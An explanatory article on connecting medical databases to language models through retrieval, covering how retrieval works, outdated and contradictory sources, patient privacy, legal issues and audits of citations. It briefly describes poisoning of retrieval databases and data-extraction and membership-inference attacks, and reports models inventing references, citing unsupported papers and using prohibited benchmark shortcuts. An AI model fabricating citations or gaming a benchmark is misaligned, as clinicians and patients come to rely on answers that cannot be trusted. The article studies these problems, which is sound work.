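# Connecting medical databases to language models: source quality, patient privacy and legal risks

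## How a language model uses an outside medical database

A large language model is a program that learns to produce language from a large amount of text. ChatGPT and similar chatbots run on such models. Without outside sources, a model answers a medical question from what it learned in training, which stops at some date. Many medical tools therefore search an outside collection, such as journal articles, treatment guidelines or a patient's own records, and give the model the text they find before it answers. Developers call this set-up retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The collection is called the retrieval database.

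The method has spread quickly in medicine. *Retrieval augmented generation for large language models in healthcare* (Amugongo, Mascheroni and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 70 studies from 2020 to early 2025 that applied it to healthcare. Clinicians and patients now use commercial versions on a large scale. The concerns are that the sources may be outdated or contradict one another, that they may not be trustworthy, that patient data may leak, and that the tool's owner may have no legal right to use the material.

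### From a question to an answer

In an invented example, a doctor asks an AI tool whether a 62-year-old patient who had a heart attack 14 months ago still needs a beta-blocker, a drug that slows the heart and lowers blood pressure. Doctors long prescribed beta-blockers to nearly everyone after a heart attack. Newer trials have had conflicting results on whether the drugs help patients with preserved heart function, meaning roughly that the main pumping chamber pushes out at least half of its blood with each beat. This patient's chamber pushes out 57%. The retrieval database holds the patient's record and two guidelines. The older guideline recommends a beta-blocker for three years after any heart attack. The newer one advises doctors to reconsider the drug after one year if heart function is preserved.

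Before the doctor types anything, the developer cleans the documents and splits them into passages, short pieces that the system stores and fetches whole. A passage may hold only a few hundred words of a hundred-page guideline, so the split can put a recommendation and its exception in different passages.

A separate program then turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the passage's meaning. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists even when they share few words, so the embedding for "heart attack" is close to the one for "myocardial infarction". The developer stores the embeddings in a database built for similarity searches. *SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026), a review of privacy research on these systems, calls this whole stage indexing.

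When the question arrives, the same program turns it into a list of numbers too. The system compares the question's list, *q*, with each passage's list, *p*. A common measure is cosine similarity:

similarity = (*q* · *p*) / (|*q*| × |*p*|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom divides by the lengths of the lists, so only their directions affect the score. A score near 1 means the lists for the question and the passage point in almost the same direction.

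Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. If the question is (0.8, 0.6, 0), a passage from the older guideline at (0.6, 0.8, 0) scores 0.96. A passage from the newer guideline at (0.96, 0.28, 0) scores 0.94, and one about beta-blockers for migraine at (0, 0.6, 0.8) scores 0.36. The system keeps the best *k* passages, a number the developer picks. The model receives both guidelines if *k* is 2, but only the older one if *k* is 1. The formula doesn't include dates, so an older text can rank higher on wording alone unless the developer adds a rule about dates.

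Not every system searches by embeddings. Amugongo and colleagues describe a project by Thompson and colleagues that looked for signs of pulmonary hypertension (high blood pressure in the lungs' arteries) in patients' records. The project used text patterns that an expert physician had helped to write to pull out snippets. Other designs add steps around the search, such as rewording the question beforehand or re-sorting the passages afterwards.

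The last step is the prompt, the text that the model receives. It contains standing instructions, the retrieved passages and the doctor's question. The model writes its answer from the passages and from what it learned in training. Developers usually instruct it to mark each statement with the passage that supports it, and ordinary software turns the marks into links. In the beta-blocker case, a good answer would state the 57%, cite both guidelines with their dates, and point out that they disagree at 14 months. A poor answer would cite only the older guideline, but it would still read fluently and include a working link.

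### Training and live connections

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the very many numbers that determine its output. Any one guideline in the training text slightly affects many of them, so nobody can simply find it in the model and remove it. Retrieval changes only the model's input, not its parameters. Amugongo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a question about KP.3, a COVID-19 variant. A model whose training ended before the variant appeared has no information about it, while a retrieval system can fetch recent articles and answer from those.

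With a live connection, the software queries the hospital's record system when the user asks a question, receives the current medication list, and need not keep a copy. A retrieval database usually holds a copy made earlier, which goes out of date and needs its own protection.

Health in ChatGPT, a consumer feature from OpenAI, copies a user's records into OpenAI's systems and refreshes the copy from time to time. OpenAI sells hospitals a separate product, ChatGPT for Healthcare. In *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*, from November 2026, OpenAI announced plugins for that product that work across healthcare software, along with computer-use agents, which are programs that operate other software much as a person would. Such an agent could in principle read the current chart rather than a stored copy.

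### Published knowledge and patient data

The system searches published medical knowledge and patient data in the same way, but the two are otherwise very different. Published knowledge is general and mostly meant to be shared, while patient data is about one identifiable person, who usually gave it to get care.

| Source | Who supplies it | Who usually hosts it | Who uses it through an AI tool |
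|---|---|---|---|
| Journal articles | Researchers and publishers | Publishers and public indexes; often a copy with the tool's developer | Clinicians, researchers, patients |
| Guidelines | Medical societies and public bodies | The issuing body; often a copy with the developer | Mostly clinicians |
| Drug databases | Regulators, manufacturers and commercial compilers | The compiler or the developer | Clinicians and pharmacists |
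| Coding vocabularies | Standards bodies and national libraries | The same bodies; a copy inside the search system | Developers and hospital staff |
| Records and clinical notes | Patients, clinicians and laboratories | Hospitals and their software vendors; a consumer app after the patient connects it | Clinicians and patients |
| Stored conversations | Patients, and the doctors or chatbots that reply | Consultation websites and chatbot companies | Researchers; the same patient in later chats |

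The main sources in the studies that Amugongo and colleagues reviewed were the web, PubMed and the Unified Medical Language System. PubMed is the US government's free index of biomedical articles. The Unified Medical Language System links the terms of many medical vocabularies, so a search can match "MI" in a note with "myocardial infarction" in a guideline.

Patient data also comes from less obvious sources than hospital charts. One dataset in the same review, MedDialog, contains exchanges between patients and doctors in English and Chinese from two consultation websites. Another, MedDG, draws on 17,000 conversations about digestive diseases from an online health community. A third contains 226,759 reports from a collection of chest X-rays. People who described their symptoms on a consultation site may not have realized they were supplying data for a database.

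The data's supplier, host and user are often three different organisations. In the beta-blocker case, the hospital, the only one the patient deals with, might hold the record, while a cloud company hosts the index and an AI company runs the model that processes the retrieved passages.

### Where the concerns enter

An outdated source is a genuine document whose recommendation has since been withdrawn or replaced. It causes problems during indexing if nobody removes it, and again during the search, which ranks documents by meaning rather than date. Contradictory guidelines are harder to handle. If one medical society issued both, the newer presumably replaces the older. If two societies issued them, both may still be in force, and always choosing the newer one would hide a disagreement between experts. Patient records can also be outdated. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) warns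 users that a medication may stay on the list after they stop taking it. If the beta-blocker patient stopped taking the pills in the spring, a system that reads the old list will discuss whether to stop a drug the patient no longer takes.

The similarity score measures how closely a passage matches the question, not whether the passage is true. A weak study or a careless web page can rank above a sound guideline if its wording is a closer match. Someone might also deliberately add false or altered documents to the database, which security researchers call poisoning.

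Patient data can leak at almost every step. Bodea and colleagues surveyed 72 papers and sorted the leaks into five kinds, four from data moving through the system and one from what users type into it. For example, storage may be insecure, or a retrieved passage may include more of a patient's history than the question required. The review also covers deliberate attacks. In data extraction, an attacker gets the system to reveal the text held in its retrieval database. In membership inference, the attacker works out from the system's answers whether a particular document is in the database. This can be damaging even if the system reveals none of the record's text, because a patient whose file is in a heart clinic's database, for example, has probably had heart trouble.

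Indexing usually involves copying the source material, so legal questions arise before anyone submits a query. The developer needs a licence or a copyright exception to copy guidelines and articles. Patient records also raise questions under privacy law, and many research datasets of these records come with a contract that limits what the recipient may do with them. Copyright can matter again if the model's answer reproduces a long passage from a source.

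### OpenEvidence and Health in ChatGPT

OpenEvidence is a product for clinicians that works mainly from published knowledge. Philip and Kurian (2026), in *OpenEvidence*, a review for medical librarians, report that it was released in 2023 and is free to health professionals, who must register. Advertising funds it, according to a press release from OpenEvidence. UBC Wiki's *Open Evidence* lists PubMed, the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* among the product's sources, and describes its answers as summaries of the literature with citations.

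In July 2026, OpenEvidence launched EvidenceGrade, which rates the quality of medical literature as the company's tool answers questions (Pennic, 2026, *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI*). It applies GRADE, an established method for judging how much confidence a body of evidence deserves. By then, Mount Sinai, a large hospital system in New York, had begun to put OpenEvidence inside Epic, the software that holds its patient records (Pennic, 2026, *Mount Sinai Integrates OpenEvidence AI Platform into Epic EHR*). Clinicians can then see the literature and the patient's chart on one screen, whether or not the tool itself reads the chart.

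By September 2026, 1.12 million verified US clinicians were using OpenEvidence, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI*. The company's founder, Daniel Nadler, told the outlet that they were on course to send more than 40 million queries in 30 days. A *JAMA* study published on 15 October 2026, which the French-language site iamedicale.org summarised in *OpenEvidence* (2026), analysed 271 million questions from more than 950,000 US clinicians between January 2024 and June 2026. About a third (33.1%) concerned treatment and only 13.9% diagnosis, so the beta-blocker question is typical. Depending on the specialty, between 35% and 88% of questions fell outside the doctor's own field, where a wrong answer is harder to spot. The study did not check the answers. Three of its authors work for OpenEvidence, and the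 *JAMA* group of journals licenses content to the company.

Health in ChatGPT uses medical data that patients connect themselves. OpenAI opened it to US adults on 23 July 2026, on the web and on iPhones. Schwartz (2026), in *ChatGPT Health has finally arrived on Android*, reported its arrival on Android phones on 24 November. Users on the free plan and the main paid individual plans can connect Apple Health, Android's Health Connect, the patient portals of supported US hospitals, and two health companies, One Medical and Function Health. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health*, which announced an earlier version, named the company b.well as the partner that supplies the link to US providers' records. Once the data has synced, ChatGPT can use it in any conversation, for example to compare a new lab result with earlier ones or to pick a restaurant that suits an allergy. ChatGPT cannot change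 the provider's record.

OpenAI said in its launch announcement that more than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT. That figure counts everyone who asks, so it doesn't show how many have connected their records.

OpenAI has changed its terms since the launch. In July it promised not to train its models on connected data or on conversations that used such data, whatever the user's settings. OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), dated 19 November, still excludes the synced data from training, but conversations that refer to the data may now help to improve the models, depending on the user's settings. At launch, ChatGPT also asked before it used connected records. In early December the product's help page, *Health in ChatGPT*, gave the default permission as "Allow low-risk actions", which comes after "Allow read actions" in the list of choices. Unless the user changes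 this setting, ChatGPT will probably read connected records without asking each time. The help page also rules out use of this product by hospitals and insurers, which has consequences in privacy law.

### The case for retrieval

Supporters of retrieval say it can help with the weaknesses of a model working alone. Amugongo and colleagues name three: training data is often outdated, the model tends to make things up, and its answers don't show where they came from. With retrieval, a developer can add a new guideline on the day it appears, and the model can use it without the expense of retraining. Text in the prompt is also a more reliable basis for an answer than the model's memory, and experiments have found gains in accuracy as well as some failures. Finally, the reader gets a citation to check.

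That last benefit depends on somebody checking the source. An editorial published with the *JAMA* study warned that a reference does not guarantee that the tool interpreted the source correctly or that the source applies to the patient. Still, a doctor who opens the link in the beta-blocker case can see the older guideline's date within seconds, which isn't possible when the model answers from memory alone.

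Information is also easier to correct and delete when it is kept in a retrieval database than when a model is trained on it. If the developer removes an older guideline from the database, the next search cannot return it. If a patient withdraws consent, the hospital can delete the patient's record and its embeddings, whereas a model trained on the record might need retraining.

Information in an outside database is easier to update or delete, but copies can remain elsewhere. When a user disconnects an account from Health in ChatGPT, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days, but details that have already entered a conversation stay until the user deletes that conversation too. Similarly, if a developer deletes an older guideline from the database, the model can still repeat its advice, now without a citation, because the guideline was probably in the model's training text too.

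## Experiments with irrelevant, outdated and contradictory sources

Retrieval can fail because the search returns unhelpful passages or because the model uses the passages poorly. To measure this, researchers compare a model's answers to the same questions with and without retrieved text. In medical experiments, models that answered correctly on their own have answered incorrectly after receiving a real but outdated document, and in one large test the two strongest models gained nothing from retrieval.

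### Irrelevant passages

In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) followed the evidence from the search to the finished answer. They collected 200 questions, half from patients on an online consultation platform and half from practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, and Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, answered each question with and without retrieval. With retrieval, each model received the 16 highest-ranked passages from a collection of PubMed articles, textbooks, guidelines, the clinical reference StatPearls, and Wikipedia.

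Eighteen medical experts, half of them medical students and half residents or clinical fellows, then made 80,482 judgements about the passages and the 800 answers. They worked from lists of "must-have" statements, the facts that an adequate answer needs. In the beta-blocker case, one such fact might be that the newer guideline advises doctors to reconsider the drug after a year. A passage on the right topic counted as relevant only if it at least partly supported one or more of these facts.

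By that standard, only 21.8% of the retrieved passages were relevant, and for 31% of the questions, none of the 16 passages was. Together, the passages covered 40.7% of the must-have facts, with 53.6% for patients' questions and 27.8% for exam questions. This gap makes sense because the search looks for text that resembles the question, and an exam question describes a case that may not resemble the text needed to diagnose it. The search can also return passages that share words with the question but are about a different subject. When the question was whether poison ivy is contagious, it returned passages about Poison Ivy, the comic-book character, and Llama used some of this in its answer.

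Fewer than half of the retrieved passages that the models then cited were relevant (41.3% for GPT-4o and 43.0% for Llama), and GPT-4o left about half of the relevant ones uncited. In one answer, GPT-4o called 400 mg the safest single dose of ibuprofen, citing a study that had used this dose but had not examined its safety. In addition, 11.1% of GPT-4o's references and 34.5% of Llama's matched no retrieved passage. When the researchers looked up a sample of these, they could not confirm the existence of 13.3% of GPT-4o's and 77.2% of Llama's.

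The answers got somewhat worse overall with retrieval. The share of GPT-4o's answers that were free of factual errors fell from 68.0% to 62.0% (from 136 to 124 of 200 answers). This measure is strict, because one false statement fails the whole answer. The share of GPT-4o's individual statements that were factual fell by only 1.6 percentage points. Llama's share of error-free answers barely changed (39.5% to 38.5%), but its coverage of the must-have facts dropped by 5.3 points. The experts agreed only moderately about which statements were factual, so the fall in factuality is less certain than the poor quality of the search.

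Llama covered 39.4% of the must-have facts for which the search found no support, compared with 46.7% of the same facts when it answered without the search. It had apparently left out facts that it could have supplied from training. A reader would have trouble noticing this, since an answer that lacks a warning can look as complete as one that includes it.

### Better searches and filters

Kim and colleagues then tried to fix both weaknesses with methods developed by other researchers. To improve the search, they had the model answer the question without retrieval, then used its answer and reasoning as the search query. If a question describes a fever and a rash, the model's answer will name diseases that could cause them, and the search can then find passages about those diseases.

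To remove irrelevant passages, the researchers trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B on 3,200 pairs of questions and passages that the experts had judged. This filter outputs "yes" or "no" for each of the top 256 passages. The answering model receives the highest-ranked passages that pass, up to 32 in these tests. If none pass, it answers without any passages.

The researchers tested the result on 2,374 new questions from five medical benchmarks, with nine models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

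| Model | No retrieval | Conventional retrieval | Better search and filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.9 | 56.0 | 60.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.0 | 66.7 | 68.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.2 | 69.9 | 73.3 |
| MedGemma-27B | 71.4 | 70.3 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.1 | 70.7 | 73.3 |
| GPT-4o | 75.7 | 75.8 | 76.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.3 | 75.6 | 77.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.2 | 76.2 | 77.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.5 | 79.9 | 81.5 |

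Conventional retrieval lowered the scores of six of the nine models. The repaired version beat conventional retrieval for every model, but its advantage over no retrieval shrank as the models got stronger, from 6.6 points for the weakest to zero for the top two. On 1,278 published clinical cases from the *JAMA* journals, GPT-5.4 scored 85.4% alone, 80.4% with conventional retrieval and 84.4% with the repaired version. The one-point difference between GPT-5.4 alone and with the repaired version could be chance, but the five-point loss from conventional retrieval probably isn't.

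Kim and colleagues suggest that extra information can make a strong model less accurate because the model has already learned most of what textbooks and older articles contain, so good passages add little and bad ones can still cause errors. The benchmarks mostly test this established knowledge and rarely involve last month's guideline, a hospital's own protocol or a particular patient's record, which are the main reasons to use retrieval in medicine. The results are therefore evidence against the assumption that retrieval always improves accuracy, but much weaker evidence against using retrieval for facts that the model cannot have learned in training.

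The repairs were also far from complete. The filter scored 0.62 on F1, a measure that combines the share of kept passages that were relevant with the share of relevant passages that were kept, where 1 is perfect. When experts separately checked Llama's answers to the *JAMA* cases, they found that 36.3% of the cited passages were still irrelevant. Using the model's draft as the query can also mislead the search. In one child's case, the draft favoured parvovirus infection, so the search returned passages about parvovirus and missed the evidence for the correct diagnosis, a tick-borne disease called ehrlichiosis.

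Results on real patients were mixed. Kim and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on 2,019 dermatology consultations from Yale's hospitals. Its first diagnosis matched a documented one 10.5 percentage points more often with the repaired retrieval system than without retrieval. But dermatologists reviewed 40 of the cases and found that the model had missed a severe or urgent diagnosis in six of them, whether it used no retrieval, conventional retrieval or the repaired system.

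Another option is to search a smaller and better collection. DiGiacomo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demo*, tried this for long COVID, where the literature is large and uneven. A specialist wrote 20 clinical questions, and GPT-4o answered them from different collections, including a single guideline, that guideline plus three systematic reviews, and all of PubMed. GPT-4o also judged the answers in pairs. Answers based on the guideline and three reviews won between 57.5% and 65% of their overall comparisons.

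A 57.5% win rate over 20 questions, with half a point for a tie, means a score of 11.5 to 8.5, which is weak evidence. The example answers are more persuasive. The one from PubMed endorsed exercise training based on a review that borrowed treatments from other diseases, although long COVID specialists warn that standard exercise programmes can make symptoms worse. Four documents may be enough for one disease but far too few for a tool that takes questions from every specialty. When Kim and colleagues restricted their repaired system to textbooks, StatPearls and guidelines, it did worse on the *JAMA* cases than the same models without retrieval.

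### Outdated documents

None of these tests varied the age of the sources. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) built a test around outdated documents, using 317 reversals in which an official source once supported one answer and now supports another. Of the reversals, 87 are medical, and the others concern law, software and the policies of online platforms. One example of medical advice that experts later withdrew or narrowed is the routine use of beta-blockers after a heart attack when heart function is preserved.

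Their term for the failure, "stale-document poisoning", is a little confusing, because nobody has falsified anything. (Retracted papers are a separate problem, since their publishers have withdrawn them altogether.)

The measure starts with the questions that a model answers correctly without retrieval. The researchers then add one outdated document to the prompt and count how many of those answers become wrong:

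overturn rate = (right without retrieval, wrong with the outdated document) / (right without retrieval)

The overturn rate counts only questions that the model answers correctly without the document, so it isolates the harm from the document. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026, answered 83 of the medical questions correctly by itself. Adding an outdated document to the prompt made 74 of those answers wrong, an overturn rate of 89%. Knowing the current guidance evidently did little to protect the model from error. The rates outside medicine were much lower, for example 12 of 46 in law and 2 of 18 in software, but those samples are small.

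How far the 89% rate applies to real tools depends heavily on the prompt. Ahmed and colleagues compared several wordings on medical questions, using two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. The neutral prompt contained only the document's year and its advice. The strongest included an instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with the model's prior knowledge. The table gives the overturn rates.

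| What the prompt contained | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Document with its year | 37.3% | 30.2% |
| Document under the label "most current" | 60.8% | 34.0% |
| Document with its year, and the instruction to follow it | 74.5% | 66.0% |
| "Most current" label, and the instruction to follow it | 76.5% | 66.0% |

The instruction roughly doubled the rate in both models. Under the neutral heading, it made 19 more answers wrong in each model and corrected none. About a third of the correct answers still became wrong without any instruction, so careful prompt writing would reduce the problem but not remove it. Ahmed and colleagues don't state outright which wording GPT-5.5 received. Its 89% is close to the medical rates of two large open models that received the instruction (85% and 91%), so I would guess that GPT-5.5 received it too.

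Developers have a good reason to tell a model to follow the retrieved document, since retrieval is meant to correct models whose training is out of date. The 12 models in the main comparison scored close to 100% on most long-settled medical reversals, but on recent ones GPT-4o scored 76% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 87%. When the prompt included the current document and the instruction to follow it, six open models each answered at least 86 of the 87 medical questions correctly. However, following the document also makes an otherwise correct model answer wrongly when the document is outdated.

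Each document in this experiment was a one-line template with a year and a recommendation, and the prompt contained only one document. A real guideline passage gives reasons, exceptions and the strength of the evidence, and a real tool usually supplies several passages, perhaps including the newer guideline. These differences could make the model more cautious, or the extra detail could make the old advice more convincing, but the experiment doesn't show which would happen.

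### Publication dates and end dates

A natural remedy is to show the model the dates and let it work out what still applies. Ahmed and colleagues tested this on 50 reversals for which official sources make clear when the old advice ended. They gave the model the same old document in two prompts that differed only in the date of the question. In the first, the date fell while the advice was still valid, and in the second, after it had ended. A model that uses dates well should give the old answer to the first prompt and the new answer to the second.

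The score is the share of old answers while the old advice was valid, minus the share after it stopped applying. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that ignores the date scores 0. Two further versions of the prompt also gave the date the old advice stopped applying, one in a sentence and the other in a small table.

| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
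| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

Dates alone changed little because a publication date doesn't show when advice expires. Guidelines can go out of force within two years or still apply after ten. To answer correctly from dates alone, a model must already know when the guidance changed, and models seem to be bad at this. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy fell sharply when models were asked what an earlier version of a guideline had recommended.

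An explicit end date makes the problem much easier, because the model only has to check whether the question's date is before or after it. The two large models could do this almost perfectly. Ahmed and colleagues found evidence inside the models that supports this explanation. When they copied the internal numbers representing the question's date from one prompt into the other, the model's preferred answer shifted strongly towards the one that fitted the copied date. Copying the numbers for the document's own date had almost no effect. Some of the components involved were also active when the models compared ordinary dates or checked whether a number passed a threshold.

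Having the model check whether a document is outdated before it answers may not be enough. In a separate test, Llama-3.1-8B classed all 87 outdated medical recommendations as superseded, but it did the same to 39 of the 87 current ones. Recognizing outdated recommendations also didn't prevent wrong answers. When instructed to follow the document, the model still gave wrong answers to 35 of 53 questions that it could answer correctly without the document.

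A guideline can't include its own end date, because nobody knows that date when the guideline is published. Somebody has to add it to the database when the guidance changes, as part of routine maintenance. Advice can also expire for only some patients. In the beta-blocker example, the newer guideline changes the advice for people with preserved heart function, so a single end date for the whole older document would be too crude.

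### Ranking newer documents higher

Outdated documents do no harm if they never reach the model. Ahmed and colleagues therefore tested a re-ranker, a program that re-sorts the search results before the model sees them. It takes the top four documents and scores each one:

score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 if the text has explicit wording about superseded guidance

Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the index to 1 for the newest. In the beta-blocker example, the older guideline had a similarity of 0.96 and the newer one 0.94, so a plain search put the older one first. If these are the oldest and newest documents in the index, and neither has the special wording, the older one now scores 0.48 and the newer one 0.97. But in an index that spans 40 years, a guideline that is four years newer gains only 0.05 from its date, which a modest difference in wording could cancel out.

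The researchers gave the system one current and two outdated documents for each question and tested it with Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o on medicine and law. When the documents had correct dates, the failure rate fell by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points. For GPT-4o in medicine, it fell from 62.1% to 52.9%, so more than half of the answers were still wrong. Without dates, the benefit mostly disappeared. With false dates, the re-ranker never put the current document first, so it did worse than a plain search. In an earlier, easier test, a simple rule to prefer the newest document cut GPT-4o's failures from 16 of 66 to zero, but Ahmed and colleagues don't treat that as a realistic estimate.

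The test also didn't cover disagreements between medical societies, where the re-ranker would simply favour whichever society published last.

### Contradictory abstracts

Such disagreement is common in the research literature, where an old study and a new one may reach opposite conclusions and neither is retracted. *Contradictions in Context* (Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues, 2025) studied its effect with 1,476 medicines from the Therapeutic Goods Administration, Australia's medicines regulator. Each medicine's official leaflet answers six standard questions, including ones about side effects and taking it with other drugs. The study used the leaflets as the correct answers and had models answer the same questions from PubMed abstracts.

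For each question, the researchers gathered up to 20 abstracts spread over the years 1975 to 2025, preferring highly cited ones. They found abstracts for 1,074 of the medicines. A separate program looked for similar sentences in different abstracts and estimated how likely it was that one contradicted the other. The researchers used these estimates to make three sets of five abstracts per question: those that best matched the question, those that contradicted the rest of the pool most, and those that contradicted it least.

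Five open models answered from each set, ranging from the 0.27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 to Mixtral-8x7B, with 46.7 billion. All five did worse with the most contradictory abstracts than with the best-matching ones. Javadi and colleagues report an average fall of 18.2% in their main score, but their table of results shows a fall of about 12.6%, from an average of 0.131 to 0.114.

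Contradiction probably explains only a small part of this fall. The difference between the most and least contradictory sets was about 3.5%. Most of the loss appeared as soon as the models stopped receiving the best-matching abstracts, whether or not the replacements contradicted one another. The formula for choosing the best matches also favoured newer abstracts, so the comparison mixes relevance, age and contradiction, and no part of the experiment changed only the publication year.

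The score is also a problem because it counts the words that an answer shares with the official leaflet. A medically correct answer in different words can score badly, while an answer that copies most of a sentence but leaves out "not" can score well. The contradiction detector has a similar limit. It compares single sentences, so it can miss that two trials with opposite results may both be right because they studied different patients.

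The study is more useful as a description of the literature. Most of the abstracts from before 2000 had low contradiction scores, while around half or more of those from 2010 on had high ones. A search across several decades will therefore often return abstracts that appear to disagree, even when they match the question well. *HealthContradict* (2025) offers a cleaner design for future tests because it pairs each of its 920 health questions with two documents that contradict each other, but its experiments used only small models of 1 to 8 billion parameters.

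### Which results extend to newer models

Much of this evidence comes from models that are now old. The finding that conventional retrieval can lower accuracy has the strongest support in newer models, because Kim and colleagues repeated that part of their study with GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B and found accuracy losses in both. Their experts examined the passages and citations only for GPT-4o and Llama, so it is unclear whether GPT-5.4 cites irrelevant passages as often as those models do.

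The GPT-5.5 result shows that a much newer model can still abandon correct answers when given outdated documents. The comparison of prompts, the test of end dates and the re-ranker experiment used GPT-4o and open models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, and have not been repeated with newer models. Newer models may well do at least as well, since the large models handled end dates far better than the small ones, but none of these studies tested this. The Australian experiment has not been extended to a leading model either.

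Commercial tools may also behave differently. Kim and colleagues tested systems that search once and then answer, and they left out products such as OpenEvidence. A system that searches several times could detect that a guideline is outdated and look for its replacement, but it could also collect more irrelevant text.

### Missing and mismatched entries in patient records

Patient records can also be inconsistent. Outpatient notes often mention that a patient has started, stopped or paused a drug when the structured medication history for the same visit does not, according to *Characterizing Treatment-Context Medication Evidence Across Clinic Notes and Structured EHR Medication History* (2026). Neither source is necessarily wrong, since the doctor may have written the note before anyone updated the list.

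*EHR-RobustGym* (Qiao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is the best controlled test of how models cope with flawed records. It used MIMIC-IV, a research database of de-identified hospital records from 365,000 patients. The models worked as agents, retrieving information themselves rather than receiving ready-made passages. They wrote database queries, read the results and tried again, much as a tool with a live connection to a hospital's records might.

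The test consists of 1,008 pairs of questions. One question in each pair can be answered from the record, and the other differs in a single condition that the record doesn't support. The entry may be missing, a value may be blank or contradict the question, or the events may not be related as the question assumes. In one example, the question asks for the first insulin dose after a patient's potassium rose above 6.0. The record shows 10 units at 09:00, but the high potassium result came at 10:00 and no insulin followed it. The correct response is that there was no such dose, with evidence from the record, so an agent that reports the 10 units is wrong even though that entry exists.

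Seven models accessed through online services succeeded, on average, on 62.2% of the answerable questions and 37.9% of the unanswerable ones. GPT-5.4 scored 78.3% on the answerable questions and 55.8% on the unanswerable ones, compared with 83.4% and 58.4% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 62.5% and 26.3% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Questions about medications were hard even when the record held the answer. GPT-5.4 got 63.2% of the answerable medication questions right and 53.8% of the unanswerable ones.

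GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, declined to answer 80.6% of the unanswerable questions, but only about a third of those refusals rested on adequate evidence from the record, so more refusals would not solve the problem. Consistency was also poor. In four attempts at each question, GPT-5.4 succeeded at least once on 82.4% of the questions but all four times on only 44.5%, so a doctor who asked the same question twice could easily get two different answers.

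Instructions to check the evidence had little effect on most of the models and did not improve GPT-5.4's performance on unanswerable questions. Training on similar tasks helped much more. It raised the score of Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, from 12.1% to 70.4% on answerable questions and from 5.9% to 62.6% on unanswerable ones, where it then outperformed GPT-5.4.

Qiao and colleagues changed only the questions, so their test covers records that conflict with a question but doesn't directly cover two medication lists that conflict with each other. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. In its 750 cases, also from MIMIC-IV, an agent must search both structured data and doctors' notes, reconcile them, and decide whether, for example, the hospital followed a protocol. The agent can answer yes or no, or report that data is missing or that the case is medically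 ambiguous.

The 16 systems tested reached the reference verdict in 65.3% to 76.1% of cases. A group of AI models had set the reference verdicts, and clinicians checked a sample of them. Every system gave a firm answer to undecidable cases more often than it withheld one on decidable cases. Some correct verdicts relied on prohibited shortcuts, and accuracy fell by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points when the researchers discounted them.

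## Audits of the sources that medical AI tools cite

In the experiments above, researchers mostly chose the documents and watched what the models did with them. In an audit, they ask a working tool questions and check the sources it cites. Audits often describe sources as "credible", which can mean that the source exists, that it supports the sentence that cites it, or that it deserves a doctor's trust. A citation can pass one of these tests and fail another. In the beta-blocker example, a link to the older guideline leads to a real document that does recommend three years of treatment, but the advice is outdated.

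### Whether the source exists

Chatbots that answer from memory often invent references. Retrieval has largely solved this problem in OpenEvidence. *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026) examined all 4,979 citations that the tool gave for 150 standard prompts. It confirmed no invented references, although three abstracts had attribution errors. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of 11 studies, also found that the tool avoided made-up citations.

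Some other systems still invent citations. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested AI agents on unsolved biomedical research questions. Almost all the citations were real except those from one model, GLM-5.1, which mostly made up registration numbers for clinical trials. Software can catch these errors by looking up each number, so invented citations are the easiest of the three problems to fix.

### Whether the source supports the statement

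Checking whether a cited page supports a sentence takes more work, because somebody has to read the page and compare the two. Lotan and colleagues did not attempt it. In *OpenBioRQ*, an AI judge compared 4,649 real citations with the claims attached to them. It found that 37.4% of the cited papers supported the claim, 46.7% partly supported it, and 15.9% were the wrong paper. A second AI judge put the share of wrong papers at 10.6%.

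The best recent evidence on ordinary health questions, as opposed to research questions, concerns Google's AI Overviews, the Gemini-written summaries that appear above search results. In September 2026, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations that OpenAI published with grading criteria written by physicians (*Does the Citation Matter?*, 2026). Google returned an overview for 96.4% of the questions.

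The researchers split the overviews into 24,060 statements. About half (12,175) had checkable citations. Another 20.8% were factual claims with no citation, and the rest were headings, conversational text, or statements whose cited page the researchers couldn't retrieve. The researchers then used HallOumi, a model built to compare statements with source documents, to look for support in the cited pages. It found support for 47.1% of the checkable statements.

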